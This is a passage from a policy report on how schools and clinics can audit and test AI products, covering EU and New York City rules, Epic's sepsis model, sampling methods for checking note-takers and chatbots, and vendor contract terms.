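Another weakness is that the auditor's duty to the buyer is unclear. Fathom reports that the law has hardly begun to settle who is liable when a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. If nobody is liable, a mandatory audit will create less of the pressure that made liability work so well in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues.

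### Self-assessment in the EU

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it decides who gets into a school, marks pupils' work, judges what level of education a pupil should receive, or watches for cheating in exams. Software that grades essays would count as high-risk, but a chatbot that only helps with homework usually would not.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical documents and allow for human oversight. But it lets providers of education systems assess their own products, a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own documents and quality procedures, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outside body has to review it, though a parent who sees the CE mark on grading software may well assume that one did. Clinics can be better off, because EU device rules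 already require an outside body to assess many AI products that count as medical devices.

The Act does at least back the self-attestation with fines. A company that breaches the duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small business, the limit is the lower of the two.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. A school that sees "EU AI Act compliant" on a vendor's website should ask for the signed declaration and the name of the person who signed it.

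### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest experience with a law requiring AI audits. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it.

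The main measure is an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 70 of 200 women (35%), the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a long-standing US employment law guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if an employer's tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider cannot tell a company that uses no such tool from one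 that has decided its tool does not count. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

CDT likewise says the law appears too narrow to change how employers behave. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

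Local Law 144 requires yearly independent audits with a defined measure and public results, which is more than most AI certificates offer. It failed mostly because employers could decide that it did not apply to them, and nobody checked those decisions. A law on educational AI could easily leave schools with the same gap. For example, a vendor might say its grading software only "supports teachers" and so falls outside the rules. Gujarat avoided this problem because the court had determined which plants needed an audit.

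### The states' case against OpenAI

General consumer protection law applies regardless of how a vendor views its own product. Texas used it against Pieces, and in October 2026 states sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled consumers about safety. Because OpenAI is large, those allegations may take years to resolve.

Lawsuits like these can uncover evidence that voluntary evaluation cannot. METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it and publishes what Anthropic agrees to release, but a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. Those documents may still stay under seal, and the case may settle before anyone outside it reads them.

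## What a school or clinic can test alone or with others

A school can test a chatbot before pupils use it, without waiting for the states' case against OpenAI. A clinic can compare an AI note-taker's drafts with what patients said. Small deployers seldom do either, largely because they lack the staff.

### Who has the staff to test

The best figures on local testing come from American hospitals. According to ONC, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, such as sepsis alerts, in their record systems in 2024. Of those, 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some of their models on data from their own hospital or health system. ONC also reported results by type of hospital, but those figures apparently count only hospitals that had checked most or all of their models.

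| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Checked accuracy | Checked for bias | Monitored the models in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a group of hospitals | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |

Belonging to a group affects whether a hospital tests its AI models much more than size does. A small hospital in a group can use the group's data scientists, so small deployers can apparently manage testing when they share the work. The difference between hospitals in groups and independent ones may be overstated, though, because a hospital could report testing that its group did on another hospital's patients.

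AI note-takers have spread quickly since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 73% of hospitals used them in 2025. It did not measure how many hospitals had tested them, and neither survey covered doctors' clinics.

Schools have fewer specialists. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of 607 school technology leaders, found that 78% of districts with fewer than 1,750 pupils have only one to three IT staff. Chalkbeat, an education news site, quotes a former salesperson who was pitching to a rural Texas superintendent when the superintendent had to leave the call to drive a school bus. The survey also found that just over half of all districts require vendors to provide information on the safety of their products. This is better than not asking, but districts usually receive only the vendor's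 own statement.

*Early Adopter Districts and AI* (Berardino, Guin and Dusseault, 2026) studied 45 districts that adopted AI early and found that even there, new features often appear before a district has finished vetting the old ones. Most of these districts judged their tools by usage data or test scores, neither of which would reveal a harmful reply to one pupil.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned the value of local testing from a model made by Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of hospital record software. Epic released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

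In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model scored 0.63 on a measure of how well it separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

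Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a stricter definition and dropped scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients. A hospital reading Epic's information sheet could not have known how much the reported accuracy depended on that definition, just as buyers could not know what Pieces meant by "severe".

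Another hospital would not have learned much from Michigan's figure either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

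In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which a hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, after each system had tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
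| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one at every site, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were close to the independent results. Wong and Singh had also worked on the critical 2021 study, so the better result was not due to more lenient testers.

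But a hospital still could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Michigan also had no reliable score for 30% of its patients with sepsis, because they met the sepsis criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model locally. An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that this matches the guidance Epic gives its customers. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

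### A week's test of an AI note-taker

Two staff members at a four-doctor clinic can check 300 consultations in a week, though the clinic could not study 227,091 visits. The clinic can run a month's trial in which the doctors write their own notes as usual while the AI note-taker drafts notes that nobody relies on. With patients' consent, the clinic keeps its own copies of the recordings, because if the vendor deletes its copies within a day, the clinic will have no recordings to check the drafts against.

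At 25 patients per doctor per day, a month produces about 2,000 consultations, and a spreadsheet can pick 300 of them at random. If staff chose the cases, they would probably pick the interesting ones, and the error rate would be wrong for the clinic as a whole. Staff can add difficult cases, such as consultations with an interpreter, as long as they count them separately.

Before anyone reads a draft, the clinic defines each grade of error in writing. An error is serious if a doctor who acted on the note could injure the patient, as with a missing allergy or a wrong dose. It is moderate if it could cause a delay or a repeat visit, and minor otherwise. Omissions should count as much as inventions, since the drafts in the Stanford pilot left things out far more often than they made things up.

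Two staff members who did not see the patients then check every draft against its recording, each without seeing the other's grades. A doctor settles any disagreements. If each case takes seven minutes, each reviewer needs 35 hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, their time costs $4,200. With perhaps ten more hours each, the reviewers could also grade the doctors' own notes of the same consultations, mixed in with the drafts, unlabelled. The clinic would then know whether the software makes serious errors more often than its doctors do.

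Separate reviews also let a school or clinic estimate how many serious errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds eight, the second finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors on the first list, so the second reviewer's six are probably about half of all the serious errors, which puts the total at about 12. Together the reviewers found ten, so they both missed about two. The true number may be higher, because an error that one person overlooks is often hard for anyone to spot.

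### What zero, three or ten serious errors would mean

The table gives the range of true error rates consistent with each result, at 95% confidence. The last column assumes the clinic writes 25,000 notes a year.

| Serious errors in 300 drafts | True rate could be | Serious errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to about 1% | up to about 250 |
| 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% | about 50 to 720 |
| 10 | 1.6% to 6% | about 400 to 1,500 |

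Finding no serious errors is good news, but by the rule of three the product could still make one every working day. With three errors, the clinic could reasonably use the product if doctors read each draft closely before signing. With ten, it should refuse the product unless the doctors' own notes turned out to be about as bad.

A small test is much better at refuting an impressive claim than at confirming one. If a vendor's true rate of serious errors were 1 in 1,000, a clinic checking 300 drafts would find three or more only about once in 280 tests. Even one serious error in 300 drafts would be strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000, provided that the clinic and the vendor define "severe" the same way. The clinic could therefore catch a badly exaggerated claim in a week, although confirming the same claim would take years of reading.

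The test would probably miss an error that occurs in only 1 note in 1,000, and it gives little information about small groups of patients. If six of the 300 consultations used an interpreter and all six drafts were sound, the error rate for such patients could still be as high as 39%. The reviewers cannot see what the vendor does with the recordings, so the clinic needs the contract and the full SOC 2 report to check that. They also cannot tell whether doctors who read drafts carefully in the first month will still do so in the tenth.

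### Testing a school chatbot with scripted messages

A school has no past conversations to check, and it should not test a chatbot on pupils in distress, so adults have to play the pupils. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Leslie Eaves of the Southern Regional Education Board, which advises 16 states, said adults should test AI tools before students see them.

A counsellor and two teachers could test a chatbot by writing 60 worrying messages in the words their pupils use, including slang, misspellings and the languages pupils speak at home. Some would be blunt and others indirect, such as a remark that exam results won't matter because the writer won't be around in June. A few should come only after a long exchange about homework, since a chatbot may handle the tenth message differently from the first. The staff should also add 20 harmless messages that look alarming,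 such as a question about the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet*, because teachers will learn to ignore the chatbot's alerts if it flags these.

They send the messages from a pupil's account, with the school's settings, and send each worrying one five times, for a total of 300 conversations. They repeat these messages because an AI model can answer the same words differently each time. If a chatbot mishandles a message one time in five, a single attempt has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and five attempts reduce that to 33%. Two staff then grade the replies separately. A reply is a serious failure if it describes a method of self-harm, goes along with a plan, or fails to direct a pupil in danger to a person who can help. If the vendor promises to alert staff, someone should send a message on a Friday evening and note who is alerted and when.

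The school should read its results differently from the clinic's, because a chatbot that misunderstands a certain kind of message may do so all five times. The 300 conversations may therefore provide little more information than the 60 messages. Even with no serious failures, the school should assume that up to about 5% of such messages could still go wrong. If three serious failures all come from one message, the vendor may have a single gap to close, but three failures on unrelated messages suggest a wider problem. Ten serious failures should end the purchase, because in a school where 50 conversations a term touch on self-harm, a failure rate of 10 in 300 would mean one or two dangerous replies every term.

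The school should describe any failures to the vendor but not share the script, so that the vendor cannot fix only those exact messages. After the fix, the staff should write new messages.

Scripts can also test for unfair marking. Sequeira reports that one teacher found an AI tool was penalising or misreading English learners, and that the pupils had noticed. A school could submit ten essays twice, once in fluent English and once with mistakes typical of a learner, and compare the marks for content. But scripts cover only what the staff thought to ask, and they do not show how a pupil who talks to the chatbot every night for six months will come to depend on it.

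### Widening use in stages

A deployer can keep testing a product after putting it into use, by checking everything at first and then gradually checking less. In a pilot that Utah began on 5 October 2026, AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the schedule of checks. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

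Mistakes become harder to catch at each stage. In the first, the physician can stop them. In the second, a patient may use the wrong cream for a while before anyone corrects it, and in the third, most mistakes will go unseen. If the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, the true error rate could still be 3%, and if the first 500 are, it could be 0.6%. Those rates are tolerable for acne because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, but they would be too high for insulin.

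A clinic could adapt the schedule to its note-taker by checking the first 100 notes against the recordings before signing them, the next 400 within a day, and 20 a week after that. It should decide in advance how many serious errors will send it back a stage, because staff used to the time saved will be reluctant to go back. The weekly sample can detect large changes in the error rate. If serious errors rose from 1% of notes to 10%, the reviewers would go from finding one every five weeks to about two a week. If the rate only doubled, they might take many months to notice.

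Schools can introduce an AI tool a few classrooms at a time. Sumner County in Tennessee tried an AI reading tool for five days in one sixth-grade class, then in half of its sixth-grade classes, and kept it. The other half gave the district a comparison group, which few pilots have. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* suggests that districts decide what improvement would look like and how they will measure it after 90 days or a semester. A five-day trial in one class can show that pupils cannot log in or that teachers dislike the tool, but it would almost certainly miss a harmful reply that occurs once in 5,000 conversations.

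### Retesting after a model update

An update can invalidate any of these results, so the clinic should make its first test easy to repeat. While checking each case, the reviewers can list the facts the note must contain, such as the drug, the dose, any allergy and the date of the next appointment. When the vendor changes the model, the clinic runs the same recordings through the new version and checks the drafts against the lists. At a minute each, 300 drafts take five hours. This quick check will miss invented details that the lists don't cover. The clinic has to store the recordings as securely as its other patient records.

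Testing both versions on the same cases also makes a small test more sensitive. Suppose the old version made serious errors in three cases and the new one in nine, with two cases in common. The new version added seven serious errors and removed one. If the two versions were equally good, a split that bad would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Three and nine errors on two separate sets of cases would be weaker evidence that the new version is worse.

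The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues kept calculating the old Epic model's scores in the background after the new model took over the alerts, so they could compare the two on the same patients. A clinic could instead ask its vendor to run a new version in the background for two weeks before switching to it.

### Sharing the work

Testing gets much cheaper when deployers divide it up. A clinic checking 3,000 notes alone would need 700 hours of staff time, or $42,000 at the $60 an hour assumed above. If 100 clinics with the same note-taker each checked 30 notes by the same rules, each would spend seven hours, or $420. If they found no serious errors, the average rate of such errors across the clinics would be below about 0.1%. They would also see whether one clinic's notes were much worse than the others'. All the clinics would need to use the same version of the product,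 and somebody would have to write the rules and collect the results.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit with about 3,000 members, including Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health, planned a national network of laboratories to test AI before hospitals bought it. After 16 months it certified its first partnership, which would test models on data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the partnership could measure performance on a nationally representative data set but could not test a model for a particular health system. For Epic's sepsis model, a national figure would have hidden the difference between Michigan's 0.82 and MetroHealth's 0.92. A clinic that will never run its own test would still learn more from a national figure than from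 the vendor's brochure.

The plan also met political opposition. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said of CHAI, "They don't speak for us." He called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join. The worry has some merit, since large companies and hospitals could use a shared laboratory to set standards that small vendors cannot afford to meet. But the criticism came with no replacement for small clinics. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI had certified two laboratories by then and later scrapped the network.

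CHAI has since moved from testing products to helping hospitals choose and manage them. It formed a partnership with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and on 1 October 2026 it released an "AI Intake Playbook" and a set of common controls for bringing in new tools. The partnership could give hospitals a reason to follow this advice, because they work hard to keep their accreditation. But hospitals still have to test the tools themselves, and most small clinics are not accredited by the Joint Commission.

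Universities could do some of the shared work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University describe a kit they built for outside assessors, with interview questions, a grading scheme and a report template. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing allocation system, and found specific problems in both. The kit is free online, so a group of school districts could ask a nearby university to apply it to a chatbot they all use.

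### Approved lists and shared agreements

Schools already share some of their legal work. The California Student Privacy Alliance wrote a standard data privacy agreement and keeps a searchable database of the vendors that have signed it, so a district does not have to negotiate those terms from scratch. Like a privacy seal, the agreement covers pupils' data but not the advice a chatbot gives them.

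*Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that vendors submit evidence of testing and compliance to the state, which would list approved vendors in a public registry. A district could still buy from other vendors but would have to carry out the full review itself. The memo also calls for independent evaluation of high-risk systems and for approvals to expire after three years unless the evidence supports renewal. AI products can change a lot in three years, so states should also require a retest after each major change. Without independent tests, the registry would mostly reflect how well vendors complete forms, as Energy Star's did before 2010.

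In the CoSN survey, 55% of technology leaders preferred non-binding state guidance on protecting pupils who use AI, while 24% wanted the state to supply approved options and 15% wanted formal requirements. One reason for preferring guidance is that states often impose duties without paying for them. In OSSE's *The State of AI in District of Columbia LEAs* (2026), a survey of 39 school authorities in Washington, DC, respondents ranked model policies first among seven kinds of support, and vetting templates and purchasing recommendations last. Templates may have been unpopular because they leave the school to do the vetting.

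The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and acknowledges that the quality of their work is unclear. None of the existing certificates for AI assessors comes from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The government is therefore starting with the assessors, by convening a consortium to write a code of ethics and a list of the skills they need, as a step towards a professional register. It has also set aside £11 million for new assessment methods.

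The roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products, so a British school may eventually be able to look up whether an assessor is competent, but not whether a chatbot is safe. The government was also cautious about certifying assessors' methods. In cybersecurity, a comparable process takes six months to a year on average, and many companies have declined to go through it because of the cost.

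### Contract terms that move the risk to the vendor

A deployer can try to hold the vendor responsible for whatever it can't test itself. A promise of "industry-leading accuracy" is useless here, because nobody can show that the vendor broke it. A warranty on the error rate needs to define a serious error and specify the sample, who counts the errors and the remedy. The clinic should insist on counting the errors itself rather than relying on the vendor's system, as Pieces' guarantee did.

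The weekly samples of 20 notes could be used to check a vendor's warranty, since they add up to 260 in a quarter. Suppose the vendor warrants no more than one serious error per 100 notes. A vendor that just met that promise would average 2.6 serious errors per quarterly sample. If the contract counted six or more as a breach, that vendor would breach it in about 5% of quarters, while a vendor with a true error rate of 3% would do so in about 80%. Over a year, the vendor that just met the promise would still have nearly a one in five chance of a false alarm. The first breach should therefore lead to a joint check of 300 more notes, and only a second should lead to a refund.

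The remedy must also be worth something, since liability protected buyers in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues only because sellers could not escape it. If the contract caps the vendor's liability, a clinic can ask for a higher cap for patient injuries and data leaks, and for proof that the vendor's insurance covers AI errors. Even then, a start-up may fail before it pays a claim. Los Angeles schools paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, a company that later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges. Paying monthly would limit such a loss better than any warranty.

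The contract should entitle the deployer to complete reports from any assessor the vendor cites, including results the vendor left out of the public version. It should also let the deployer discuss them freely with other customers, unlike Evolv's non-disclosure agreements. FAS also recommends a right to an independent audit and yearly performance updates. These rights cost the vendor little until someone uses them, so a small school may find them easier to get than a higher liability cap.

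Vendors should give written notice, perhaps 30 days, before they change the underlying model, and name the old and new versions, so that the deployer knows when to retest. The deployer also needs the right to stay on the old version while it retests, or to suspend payment if that is impossible. The contract should still let the vendor fix a security fault or a dangerous answer overnight and explain afterwards.

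The contract should let the deployer leave with a refund for the unused months after a failed retest, an unannounced change or a serious incident. It should also require the vendor to return the deployer's data in a format other products can read, since a school that leaves could otherwise lose years of records, and to certify that it has deleted its own copies. Allentown, a large Pennsylvania district, requires vendors to agree that the district owns the chat logs, and not to sell pupils' data or use it to train AI models.

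Vendors will often tell a single clinic that their standard terms are not negotiable. A state or a group of districts can write the terms once and make them a condition of sale for all its members, which is probably the biggest advantage of buying together. A clinic buying alone should ask for a one-year term and the right to end the contract early before it asks for a warranty. To enforce a warranty, it has to prove how often the product failed, perhaps in court, but it can end the contract as soon as its own reviewers stop trusting the product's notes.
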